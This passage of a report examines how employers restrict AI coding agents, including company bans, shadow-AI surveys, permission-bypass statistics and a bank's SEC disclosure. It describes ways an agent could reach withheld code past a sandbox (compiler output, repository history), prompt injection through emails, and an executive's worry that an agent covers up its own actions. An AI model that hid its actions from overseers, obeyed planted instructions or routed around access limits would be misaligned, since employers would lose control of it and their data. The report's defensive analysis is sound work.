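All four authors work for Accomplish AI, which also paid for the tests. They give no error intervals for the changes in success and cost, and three runs per task are too few to rank agents with similar results, such as Sonnet 5, which lost 18.3 points, and Luna, which lost 18.0. The gap between Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it is probably real for these tasks. It may not carry over to work like Ines's web form, which involves installing less system software. The test measured how the restrictions changed success and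 cost, but not how many attacks or accidents they would prevent.

### Withholding part of a codebase

Sometimes an employer wants an agent to work on a program without seeing all of its code. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes Roy's attempt to do this at the University of Iowa. He uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of its files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models, and he doesn't want them to reach the AI model's provider. But the compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, has to read those files, and the agent has to run the compiler to test its changes.

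The sandbox can't enforce this rule because it identifies files by their location and doesn't distinguish between programs. The agent starts the compiler itself, under the same account, so a rule that blocks the agent also blocks the compiler. A container has the same problem, since the compiler needs the protected files to be inside it. A written instruction can express the rule exactly, but nothing makes the agent follow it.

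Roy listed 15 ways the protected text could reach the model. In his setup, the permission rules and the sandbox both covered two of them. The sandbox alone covered seven, the permission rules alone covered one, and neither covered the remaining five. Those five include the repository's history, which holds copies of the files, and the compiler, which can print a file instead of compiling it. He tested only two of the routes and worked out the rest from documentation and how the commands behave, so these numbers describe gaps in the rules and don't measure how often an agent would use them.

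Adding more rules didn't solve the problem. Over five weeks, his list of forbidden commands and paths grew from 14 entries to 586. Such a list blocks the commands its author has thought of, but the agent can still combine permitted commands in new ways.

Other products have similar gaps. According to GitHub documentation cited by Roy, Copilot's setting for excluding files does not work in its command-line tool or agent mode. Cursor's ignore file likewise can't block access through the terminal or MCP tools, according to Cursor's documentation.

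An administrator has more options than Roy had. A Linux security system can let the compiler open a file while refusing the agent, but the agent could still run the compiler and read its output. Another option is a broker, a separate account that holds the secret files, builds the program and returns a filtered result. Full error messages may quote the secret code, while returning only "passed" or "failed" leaks little but withholds the errors the agent needs to correct its work. Roy considers a broker the right choice when the protected files rarely change and the agent doesn't need to edit them.

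He still uses his original arrangement. He accepts that error messages may reveal single lines, and he has not stopped the agent from reaching the code through the compiler. The arrangement reduces accidental disclosure, but it wouldn't satisfy a licence that forbids any disclosure. If Ines's employer wanted to protect the formula that prices its policies, it could run that code on another server and let the website request only the price. Her laptop would then hold no copy for the compiler or the agent to read.

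## Which organisations have refused or restricted agents, and why?

Several banks and technology companies refused or restricted coding agents in 2026, usually by ruling out one product, vendor or group of staff. No reported decision covers every coding agent, and no organisation is reported to have cited harm that an agent had already done to it. Some feared what an untested program might do on a work laptop. Others objected to how a vendor handled data, to licence terms or to the risk of copying a rival's model. In a few cases, cost or competition explains the decision at least as well as safety does.

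### OpenClaw, software nobody had vetted

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with no built-in sandbox, became a popular topic on X and LinkedIn in January 2026 under its earlier name, Clawdbot. Some employers barred it before their staff had tried it. WIRED spoke to executives at three companies, and Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes the WIRED report at length.

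On 26 January Jason Grad, chief executive of Massive, which sells internet proxy tools, told his 20 employees to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from accounts linked to work. He called it "currently unvetted and high-risk for our environment". Nobody at Massive had installed it yet, and Grad describes the company's policy as "mitigate first, investigate second". Without the rule on accounts, an employee could still have run OpenClaw at home and connected it to company email.

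An executive at Meta warned his team that they could lose their jobs for installing OpenClaw on their usual work laptops. He believed the software was unpredictable and could cause a privacy breach in an otherwise secure environment. He spoke to WIRED anonymously and described an order to his own team, so headlines that list Meta among the companies restricting OpenClaw imply a wider decision than WIRED reported.

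On 29 January, an employee at Valere, which makes software for organisations including Johns Hopkins University, mentioned OpenClaw in an internal channel for new technology. The company's president quickly replied that it was strictly banned. Guy Pistone, the chief executive, explained that OpenClaw on a developer's machine could reach the company's cloud services and its clients' credit card details and code. He also worried that it was "pretty good at cleaning up some of its actions", which would make misbehaviour harder to detect. Valere softened its position within about a week.

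A week later Pistone let Valere's research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and fixes. Using that computer avoided most of the risks he had feared, as long as nobody signed in to company accounts on it. The team advised limiting who can give OpenClaw orders and putting a password on its control panel before exposing it to the internet.

Those measures keep strangers from commanding the assistant directly, but they don't stop prompt injection, which can arrive in an email that OpenClaw has to summarise. The researchers wrote that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked".

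Pistone gave a team 60 days to investigate whether safeguards could make OpenClaw secure enough for business. He said Valere would give up OpenClaw if this didn't look possible in a reasonable time. WIRED published its report in February, before the 60 days ended.

Few other refusals are as well documented, because the chief executives of Massive and Valere gave their reasons under their own names.

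### Goldman Sachs and staff outside engineering

Goldman Sachs limits Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to engineers, under internal guidance it updated in October 2026. State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) summarises the original Bloomberg News report. Most traders and bankers lost access, but "strats", who work across trading, quantitative research and software engineering, kept it. About 12,000 of Goldman's roughly 47,000 staff are engineers, so the rule excludes most of the bank.

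Goldman's restriction covers outside agents that can write and run code by themselves. All staff can still use the firm's in-house AI assistant, which runs on models from several companies.

The traders had used these agents to monitor clients' trading flows, model market moves and positions, and prepare reports and charts. Some were frustrated to lose them. As recently as July, the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had praised "vibe coding" (building software by describing it to an AI model) by non-technical employees. He told Bloomberg that traders and bankers had built tools this way and passed them to the engineers for improvement.

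Goldman spokesperson Nick Carcaterra said that the bank offers some AI tools to employees "to determine the best use cases". According to *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* (Heaton, 2026), the bank also said that it considers factors including "productivity and risk management" when deciding which employees should have a tool in the long run. Heaton notes that Goldman has not linked the decision to any particular incident.

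These statements don't show how much safety mattered. If the summer's access was a trial, the October guidance may simply have ended it. The bank could also have acted over productivity rather than risk, if it concluded that the traders' tools took more engineering time to repair than they saved.

State of AI offers a security explanation that Goldman has not given. Code that an engineer writes with an agent usually goes through review, testing and deployment controls before it reaches anything important, but the traders were running agents on the same machines they used for client information. Heaton adds that people who have never used git, the standard program for tracking and publishing code, may publish a file they did not know existed. His article reports that 1,122 public Claude Code files leaked passwords, although that number alone does not show that non-programmers published them.

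Restricting agents by role is only a rough substitute for restricting them by access. Under a role-based rule, Ines's insurer would let her keep her agent but take one away from an analyst in the claims department, even though her account can reach the company's servers and the analyst's may not. The deletion at PocketOS and the Kiro outage at Amazon both involved agents doing technical work for technical companies.

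Goldman probably did not restrict Claude Code out of distrust of Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers had spent six months at the bank helping to build Claude-based agents for trade accounting and client onboarding, and Goldman was a lead underwriter of Anthropic's stock market listing when it imposed the restriction.

Harrison (2026), in *Goldman's shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, expects more institutions to take AI tools away from their traders and bankers, and thinks they will have good reasons. Some other banks already have limits. According to 商傳媒's *高盛收緊AI工具使用規範 金融業 AI 運用趨謹慎* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign news reports, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned in October about "rogue agents" and said the bank did not allow outside AI agents internally. It is unclear whether he meant to include coding agents the bank had licensed.

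According to the same digest, Bank of America is restricting agents' access to customers' deposits, and Citigroup bars third-party agents from logging in to accounts or trading. Both policies seem to concern agents that act for the banks' customers, so they are weak evidence of what the banks let their own programmers use.

### What the vendor may learn

Two companies restricted an Anthropic product after learning about data that the product sent to Anthropic or that Anthropic had to keep. In early July 2026 the Chinese technology group Alibaba banned employees from using Claude Code at work, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). Reuters relied on one person familiar with the order, who said Alibaba was telling staff to use its own coding platform, Qoder. Chinese media had reported the ban earlier.

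A few days before, developers had said that Claude Code checked details of a user's environment, such as the time zone and whether the user connected through a proxy, an intermediary computer that can hide a user's location. Claude Code then marked the prompts it sent to Anthropic in subtle ways that could help identify users linked to China. An Anthropic employee confirmed the feature on X on 30 June and called it "an experiment we launched in March". The employee wrote that it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect Anthropic's models against distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

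A sandbox would not have addressed this complaint, because the markers travelled inside the prompts, which Claude Code has to send to the model in order to work. A customer who objects to what a vendor puts in those prompts has to trust the vendor, inspect the program or stop using it.

The hidden code is well documented, but its connection with the ban is less certain. AsiaOne reports that the ban came after the scrutiny, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. Alibaba had other possible motives. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, in what Anthropic called the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Anthropic also restricts access by users and entities in China, so Alibaba's staff were relying on a product that Anthropic did not want them to have. The ban also moved them to Alibaba's own competing product.

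Microsoft objected to data retention. On 9 June, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 became available in GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. GitHub (2026) said the model, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, required data retention so that Anthropic could run its safety classifiers, programs that look for misuse. The next day, Microsoft blocked its own employees from using Fable 5, according to FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* (2026).

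TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that Microsoft restricted Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed Anthropic's data retention policy. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* also describes the ban as temporary. Under the policy, Anthropic would store prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, which for a coding agent could include a good deal of unreleased source code. Anthropic kept the data to detect misuse, so Microsoft restricted the model because of a safety measure.

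The review became moot on 12 June, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all users after a US government order meant to keep foreign nationals from using it. GitHub also suspended the model throughout Copilot, where the other Claude models remained available.

The Pentagon's refusal was broader. FStech reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's models and that the Trump administration designated the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued in March.

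### Meta and the risk of accidental copying

In June 2026, Meta placed strict limits on how engineers in its applied AI engineering division could use Claude Code and Codex, which compete with MetaCode, a coding assistant Meta is building. Mann reports these limits in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation*, based on internal guidelines that The Information reviewed. In one memo, Meta told some teams to pause tasks that used the outside tools, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026).

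Meta feared that output from rivals' models would get into its own training data, as The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* explains. This could happen by accident if an engineer saved code written with Claude Code in a shared repository and a colleague later included it in MetaCode's training data. The memo warned of serious escalations with partner companies if their models' output leaked in this way. Anthropic had just accused Alibaba of deliberately using output from Anthropic's models as training data.

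The evidence for this reason is stronger than for Alibaba's because it comes from Meta's own documents. Those documents describe limits and pauses in one division, and the reports do not describe a company-wide ban. Engineers in other divisions may still have been free to use both tools.

Cost was a concern at Meta too. Mann describes the company as trying to phase out expensive outside tools. Earlier in June, Meta told about 6,000 employees in a memo that it planned to limit their use of tokens, the units AI companies usually charge by. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026), Meta was building a system to track spending in real time, set budgets and send alerts about unusual increases.

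But distillation explains Meta's limits on Claude Code and Codex better than cost does. A company that mainly wanted to save money would restrict its heaviest users wherever they worked, and Meta had a separate plan for that. The limits on Claude Code and Codex applied to a division where the rivals' output was especially likely to reach a competing product.

Few employers could use Meta's reason, since it applies only to companies that train models of their own.

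### Hong Kong and the wording of a contract

Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan cut off their Hong Kong staff's access to Claude in spring 2026, apparently because of the employees' location. Goldman's bankers there lost access to Claude on the bank's internal AI platform in April. Gemini and ChatGPT remained available on the platform, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says*.

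The Financial Times, which first reported the removal, attributed it to a strict reading of Goldman's contract with Anthropic. After consulting Anthropic, the bank concluded that its Hong Kong employees should not use any of Anthropic's products. That would rule out Claude Code as well as the chat models on the platform.

Reuters could not independently establish the reason, and Goldman declined to comment. But two facts support the newspaper's explanation. Anthropic's website did not list Hong Kong among the places where it officially offered access, and its spokesperson told the Financial Times that it had never officially "supported" Claude there. Goldman also kept two other American companies' models on the same platform, which is hard to explain if it was worried about data security in general.

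JPMorgan made a similar decision, the Financial Times reported on 18 June, citing three people familiar with the matter. Staff in Hong Kong could no longer choose Claude from a drop-down list of approved models, which the newspaper attributed to the usage terms in JPMorgan's licensing agreement. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Nair, *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports*), and the bank declined to comment, according to FStech. A source quoted by FStech traces the problem to Anthropic's explicit ban on the use of its models in Greater China, including Hong Kong and Macau. International firms had been getting round the lack of local service by connecting through their corporate networks to servers elsewhere.

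The reported reason for taking the agent off the list is contractual, so it depends on the vendor and not on how safely the agent behaves. Relations between the United States and China may also have made the banks' lawyers more cautious. The US government had issued a global warning about alleged thefts of AI technology a week before Reuters reported Goldman's decision, and in June it ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its most capable models.

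商傳媒 treats the Hong Kong restriction as an early stage of the limits that Goldman introduced in October. State of AI separates the two, which is more precise because the Hong Kong restriction depended on an employee's location and the October limits depended on the employee's job. An engineer in New York, for example, kept access under both.

### Where cost or competition may explain more

In December 2025, Microsoft gave thousands of its employees access to Claude Code, including developers, project managers and designers. By May 2026 it was cancelling most of its internal licences and moving developers to GitHub Copilot CLI, its own command-line agent. The Experiences and Devices team, whose products include Windows and Outlook, was due to stop using Claude Code by late June.

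Microsoft's official reason for cancelling Claude Code licences was strategic consolidation, but according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, sources said a major cause was saving money before the end of the financial year. Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI* also considers a financial motive likely. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, presents the cancellations as a sign that AI can cost more than the employees who use it, but one company's licence decisions are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

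Competition probably mattered too. Copilot CLI lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular among Microsoft's developers. Moving those developers to Copilot CLI put pressure on the GitHub team to improve it quickly. Neither the official reason nor the sources' explanation involves a danger from Claude Code.

Amazon, by contrast, began letting its engineers use Claude Code and Codex in May 2026 (Orosz, 2026, *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*). PulseAugur's *Anthropic faces capacity crunch; Amazon lifts AI tool ban* says the earlier ban was meant to favour Amazon's own agent, Kiro. This page is a machine-written summary of a single source, so it is weak evidence of Amazon's motive. If it is right, the ban had little to do with the dangers of agents in general, since Kiro is a coding agent too.

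The table groups the decisions by the reason given, and shows who gave it and whether the organisation also had a product to promote or money to save.

| Decision | Reason given | Where the reason comes from | Own product or saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive and Valere bar OpenClaw, January 2026 | Unvetted software | Named chief executives | None reported |
| A Meta executive bars OpenClaw from his team's laptops, early 2026 | Unpredictable software, privacy | The executive, unnamed | None reported |
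| Goldman limits coding agents to engineers and strats, October 2026 | Productivity and risk | The bank's spokesperson | An in-house assistant |
| Alibaba bans Claude Code, July 2026 | Code that can identify China-linked users | One unnamed person, and the timing | Qoder |
| Microsoft bars staff from Fable 5, June 2026 | Storage of prompts and outputs | Press reports | None reported |
| Meta limits Claude Code and Codex, June 2026 | Accidental distillation | Internal documents | MetaCode, lower costs |
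| Goldman and JPMorgan withdraw Claude in Hong Kong, April and June 2026 | Contract terms | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times | None reported |
| Microsoft cancels Claude Code licences, by June 2026 | Consolidation | Official statement, though sources point to cost | Copilot CLI, lower costs |
| Amazon bars Claude Code and Codex, until May 2026 | Favouring its own agent | A machine-written summary | Kiro |

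The agents an organisation still allows are often better evidence of its motive than its announcements. Alibaba and Microsoft moved developers from another company's coding agent to their own. Worry about disclosure might explain the switch, at least at Alibaba, because source code sent to Qoder stays inside the company. Worry about an agent's access doesn't explain it, because the employer's own agent, running under the same account, could delete the same database or obey the same planted bug report. The Hong Kong decisions removed only the vendor whose terms were in question, as one would expect if the contract was the real reason.

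Goldman's October decision fits a concern about risk better than Alibaba's or Microsoft's does, because its traders lost their agents without getting a replacement and kept only the assistant they already had. The decisions at Massive and Valere also fit that concern better, since neither company had a rival product to protect. Goldman may also have wanted to save on licences, but nobody outside the bank knows how many traders had one.

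Many of these decisions were also short-lived. Valere's absolute ban lasted about a week, and Microsoft began withdrawing Claude Code within six months of offering it. Goldman restricted its traders three months after praising their work. An employer who cites one of these companies as a precedent should therefore check whether the decision still stands.

The published cases are a poor sample of employers. Reporters cover companies such as Goldman, Meta and Alibaba, and well-known products such as Claude Code. A small firm that quietly refused every coding agent would not make the news, and neither would a hospital or law firm that had blocked agents from the start. So the lack of reported total bans doesn't show that they are rare.

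## How common is unauthorised use, and do bans reduce it?

In large surveys, about half of employees say they have used AI tools at work without approval. Most of them were probably referring to chatbots. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for coding agents, or properly tested whether a ban reduces unauthorised use.

### What employees admit to

Rowe's *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’* reports that Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 people in the UK and US for the security company BlackFog in November 2025. All worked for companies with more than 500 employees. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 49% of respondents used AI tools their employer had not approved. Neither article gives the exact question, which matters because "do you use" and "have you ever used" can produce very different answers.

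Okta, which sells software for managing logins, includes the wording of its survey question in *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). In March 2026 the research firm Apprize360 asked 492 knowledge workers in seven countries whether they had ever used AI for work "WITHOUT explicit approval from your IT or security team". Of these, 52% had, and 24% said they did so regularly. The 52% includes anyone who tried an unapproved chatbot even once. Every worker in the sample had used AI in the previous three months, so the share among all office workers is probably lower.

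Other estimates of unauthorised use range from 17% in a Wolters Kluwer survey, described in Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, to 81% in UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI*.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | 1,000 employees worldwide | Using unapproved AI tools | 81% |
| Okta, March 2026 | 492 knowledge workers who use AI | Ever using AI without explicit approval | 52% |
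| BlackFog, November 2025 | 2,000 employees of larger UK and US companies | Using AI tools the employer has not approved | 49% |
| Wolters Kluwer, December 2025 | 518 healthcare professionals | Having used an unauthorised AI tool | 17% |

Healthcare workers may use fewer unauthorised tools because of strict privacy rules, or they may be less willing to admit using them. The 57% in Fierce Healthcare's headline includes people who had only encountered such a tool at work, so it isn't comparable with the other figures. All four sponsors sell products that an employer worried about unauthorised use might buy. Wolters Kluwer, which found the lowest rate, sells AI tools for healthcare.

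Okta also reports large national differences, from 67% in the United States to 31% in France. If workers made up the same proportion of respondents in every country, the French figure is based on about 50 people and has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. The gap between the United States and France is too wide to be chance, but the sample is too small to rank Australia (nearly 60%), the UK (55%) and Canada (50%).

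Senior staff are no more cautious than junior staff. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. UpGuard reports that 88% of security leaders used unapproved tools themselves, so some of the people responsible for enforcing a ban would be breaking it.

### Agents are harder to count

Most surveys put chatbots and agents in one category, although an agent can usually access far more than a chatbot. Okta reports that 68% of the workers it surveyed used AI agents, but its examples of agents include Microsoft Copilot, so a worker who asked Copilot to summarise a meeting could count as an agent user. Okta's question about unapproved use doesn't separate agents from other tools.

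BlackFog's survey comes closer, finding that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval. A connected tool may be able to read or change what is in those systems, which is much of what makes an agent risky, but the figure would also include employees who linked a meeting assistant to a calendar. The survey found that 49% used unapproved tools, so if both percentages refer to the whole sample, some people must have connected an approved tool without permission.

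IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* summarises an Osterman Research survey that did ask about agents separately. In 2026, Osterman and the software company AvePoint surveyed 750 enterprise leaders responsible for data, security or AI. Of their organisations, 21.1% could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. 17.6% could not tell whether employees used unsanctioned AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier.

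Those figures measure what leaders know, and an organisation that can account for its agents may have found hundreds of unapproved ones or none. The rise from 6.3% could mean that more tools escape notice, or that leaders have become more realistic. Leaders' confidence is a poor guide, since 72% of those who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised AI access to data had experienced an incident of unauthorised access in the previous year.

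Records from security software don't rely on people's answers, but they often count the wrong thing. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports on data from the security company Reco, which found that 80% of AI tools, including browser extensions and MCP servers, had no IT oversight. Reco counted tools, so an extension with one user counts as much as a chatbot with thousands.

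Academic research has not yet measured how common agents are at work. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, for example, analyses physicians' written comments, which can help explain why they use unauthorised tools but can't show how many employees run agents.

### Safeguards switched off in Claude Code

The best figures on agents alone come from Anthropic, which can see how customers configure Claude Code. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written a standing permission, a rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

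Many of these standing permissions are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, including one that deletes files or contacts a website, so Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the percentages refer to all users or only to those who wrote a rule. If they refer to all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited permission. If they refer only to rule-writers, about half of rule-writers did, or about 24% of all users.

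None of these figures count agents running without a sandbox. The 25% includes developers who use bypass mode inside a disposable virtual machine, as Anthropic advises, but excludes those who keep every permission prompt on and run the agent directly on a laptop with no sandbox.

The figures don't measure unauthorised use either, because a settings file doesn't record what an employer allows. Some users work for themselves, and some companies permit bypass mode on isolated machines. An analyst who installs Claude Code against company rules but changes no settings would appear to be following the rules.

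The records also predate August 2026, when auto mode became the usual default. In that mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest standing permissions so that the automatic reviewer can check the commands they would have allowed. Anthropic used the June figures to justify that change. The figures are still good evidence that many users remove prompts when they can, so an employer that relies on prompts would need to stop employees from turning them off.

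### Do bans only hide use?

The usual objection to a ban is that employees keep using the tools and stop admitting it. Brooke Johnson, an executive at the software company Ivanti, makes this case in Sharon Goldman's 2025 Fortune article, *Everyone's using AI at work. Here's how companies can keep data safe*. Her evidence is that nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it completely from management. But she doesn't compare employers with and without bans.

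People also hide AI use for reasons unrelated to a ban, such as wanting credit for the work. The software vendor Cognetryx cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. In that survey, 57% of employees said they hid their AI use and presented its output as their own.

Other evidence comes from what people say they would do. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily* cites a Software AG finding that 46% of employees would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban. *Shadow AI explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, presents a similar finding in its summary as showing that nearly half of employees do continue, which answers to a hypothetical question can't show. Even if the 46% were accurate, a ban that stopped many of the others would have reduced use considerably.

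UpGuard found that 45% of workers get around blocks on applications, but the blocks may still stop or discourage the rest.

An older survey by the security company Checkmarx doesn't show whether bans reduce use, though it is still cited as proof that they fail. The Decoder's *15% of companies ban code AI, but 99% of developers use it* reports that 15% of the companies surveyed prohibited AI coding tools while 99% of development teams used them. Some teams in companies with bans were almost certainly using the tools. But a team counts as a user even if only one member uses a tool, so a ban could have cut use in a ten-person team from nine members to one without changing the 99%. The survey also didn't measure use before the bans.

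Hidden use may be more dangerous than open use, because an employee who fears dismissal may not report an accident, and the employer can't correct bad settings it doesn't know about. If a share *s* of unauthorised use continues after a ban, and hiding makes that use *r* times as risky, the ban reduces total risk only when *s* × *r* is less than 1. With 46% continuing, the ban would increase total risk if *r* were above about 2.2, but nobody has measured *r*.

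A ban may also work better against coding agents than against chatbots, because an employee can type a question into a chatbot on a personal phone, but a coding agent needs access to the code. If the company blocks the agent on work laptops, the employee has to copy the project to another computer, which takes more effort and is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. A written rule without a technical block doesn't have this effect. The few employees who do copy the project then run the agent on machines without company settings or monitoring, so *r* could be high for them.

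### The 89% claim

Critics of bans recommend supplying approved tools instead, and often add that this cuts unauthorised use by 89%. TechRadar reports that one healthcare system saw that reduction after replacing its ban with approved tools. Vectra AI also first attributes the figure to one unnamed healthcare system, whose clinicians each saved 32 minutes a day. Later on the same page, it states as a general rule that unauthorised use falls by 89% when employers provide approved tools, and then attributes the reduction to "healthcare organizations" in the plural.

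Vectra AI credits the general rule to Healthcare Brew, a trade newsletter, in 2026. One possible source is IT Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026), from the same publisher, but that article contains no such figure. Neither TechRadar nor Vectra AI names the healthcare system or explains whether the 89% refers to people, prompts or tools. A hospital may have measured a real fall, but employers can't check it and shouldn't plan around it.

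Even a well-documented 89% figure could be misleading, because approving a tool reduces unauthorised use by definition. Suppose 100 clinicians use a forbidden chatbot and the hospital then approves it. Unauthorised use falls to zero, but the same people still send the same patient records to the same company. The hospital is safer only if approval brings other changes, such as a contract that limits what the vendor may do with the data, or settings that staff cannot change.

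The reasons employees give suggest that some would use unauthorised tools less if they had approved ones. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if the company offered no approved option. A third of the healthcare workers in the Wolters Kluwer survey said their workplace lacked the approved tools they wanted. Jessica Lamb, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told IT Brew that the problem had become much smaller as healthcare companies provided approved models and clearer rules, though this is her impression.

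Other answers suggest supplying a tool isn't enough. Among Okta's respondents who used unapproved tools, 80% said their own accounts were easier to use, 57% said approval was too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. In BlackFog's survey, 34% of all respondents used the free version of a product whose paid version their employer had approved, which may have put company data under weaker terms.

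Aona AI, which sells controls for workplace AI, reports a better-documented result from one customer that blocked unwanted AI platforms and checked what employees could submit to authorised ones. Within 30 days, unauthorised prompts fell from 446 to 32 (92.8%), and the number of unauthorised platforms in use fell from seven to two. This is evidence that blocking combined with approved tools reduces unauthorised use. But it comes from a vendor, covers one small customer and has no comparison group, and any use that moved to personal phones would probably look like a reduction.

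The nearest example for coding agents is the payroll company Gusto, which Anthropic says adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. A more convenient safeguard may have replaced an unsafe habit there, but Anthropic doesn't report how many engineers used bypass mode before or after the change.

### A study that would settle the matter

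A convincing study would test a technical block and an approved agent separately and together. Researchers could recruit companies that have neither and randomly assign their teams to four groups: the block, an approved agent with fixed settings, both, or no change for the first six months. If only the group with both improved, neither measure would be enough by itself.

A study should randomly assign whole teams because colleagues copy each other. In Okta's survey, 78% of those who used unapproved tools said that their team already did so and considered it normal. To detect a fall in unauthorised use from 50% to 40%, a study would need about 390 people in each group if they all behaved independently, and more than that because team members don't.

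Hidden use is hard to measure because a ban gives people a reason to lie. One solution is a list experiment. Half the employees see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I used an unapproved agent last month". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% used one, and nobody has had to admit it individually. This method needs a much larger sample than a direct question does. Researchers should also record what data left the company and how many credentials agents could reach, because reclassifying agents as approved would reduce unauthorised use without reducing the risk.

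### How employers find unapproved agents

Vectra AI recommends looking for unapproved AI in several places because no single method finds everything. The table applies Vectra's main methods to coding agents and adds what each could miss and what it would reveal about staff.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | What it reveals about staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network records | Connections to an AI provider | Models that run on the laptop itself | Which services each person contacts |
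| Opening encrypted traffic | Prompts and files on their way to a provider | Anything outside the company's network | Possibly private messages as well |
| List of installed programs and browser extensions | Agents on company laptops | Agents on personal computers | What software each person uses |
| Review of account connections | Agents with lasting access to mail or storage | Agents that use a saved password | Which services each person has linked |

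Finding an agent doesn't show that its use is unauthorised. An employee's personal Claude Code account and the company's licensed one may contact the same provider, so someone has to check which account is in use. An agent's actions are also hard to tell from the user's. TechRadar points out that an email sent by an agent looks identical to one sent by the user.

The methods that reveal most about an agent also reveal most about the employee using it. If Ines's employer opened her encrypted traffic, it could see that an agent had sent a claims spreadsheet to a model provider, and it might also see a message to her doctor. A list of installed programs would show the agent without exposing anything she wrote. Employers can limit the intrusion in other ways. Aona AI says it checks the contents of prompts and files without storing them. The American health system Providence gave staff an approved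 chatbot and tells them that it records their questions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Providence created its own ChatGPT*.

The harm to trust is harder to estimate. Johnson argues that employers should want staff to be open about AI use, and secret monitoring could easily lead them to hide it better instead. None of the surveys measured whether monitoring makes people more careful or more secretive. One advantage employees can have over software is that they know what they uploaded and can report it within minutes, but they are unlikely to do so if they expect to lose their jobs.

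### What followed the discovery at CB Financial Services

A company that discovers unauthorised use may have to tell regulators, customers and investors. On 11 May 2026, CB Financial Services, the parent of Community Bank in Pennsylvania, reported an incident to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, which listed companies use to disclose important events. The company had total assets of $1.58 billion in early 2026, according to Quartr's *CB Financial Services (CBFV) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

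CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) states that the bank learned on 5 May of an internal incident in which someone had handled customer information with an "unauthorized artificial intelligence-based software application". The information included names, dates of birth and social security numbers. The bank secured the data, began an investigation with outside advisers, contacted its regulators and started notifying customers as the law required.

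The incident did not interrupt accounts, payments or the bank's main computer systems, and the company expected no material effect on its finances. It still judged the incident material on 7 May because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a company must by law disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, not of detecting it. CB Financial Services filed its disclosure two business days after making that decision.

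Wilson Sonsini's *"Shadow AI" Triggers First SEC Form 8-K for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) describes the filing as the first of its kind. The firm also warns that after such an incident, financial institutions are subject to federal banking guidance and state notification laws, and face class actions. Another law firm, CohenMalad, has since invited customers who received a notice to ask about compensation.

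In June, *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reported that an employee had uploaded the customers' data and that the bank says it reached the vendor before a model could train on it. If so, finding the upload quickly prevented one kind of lasting harm, though the data had already left the bank.

The filing doesn't name the application, give the number of customers or explain how the bank found out. Nothing in it indicates that the application was an agent, and uploading one file to an ordinary chatbot could have had the same legal consequences. It also doesn't mention whether the bank had offered staff an approved alternative, so the case isn't evidence for or against bans.

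## What rules decide which agent permissions are acceptable?

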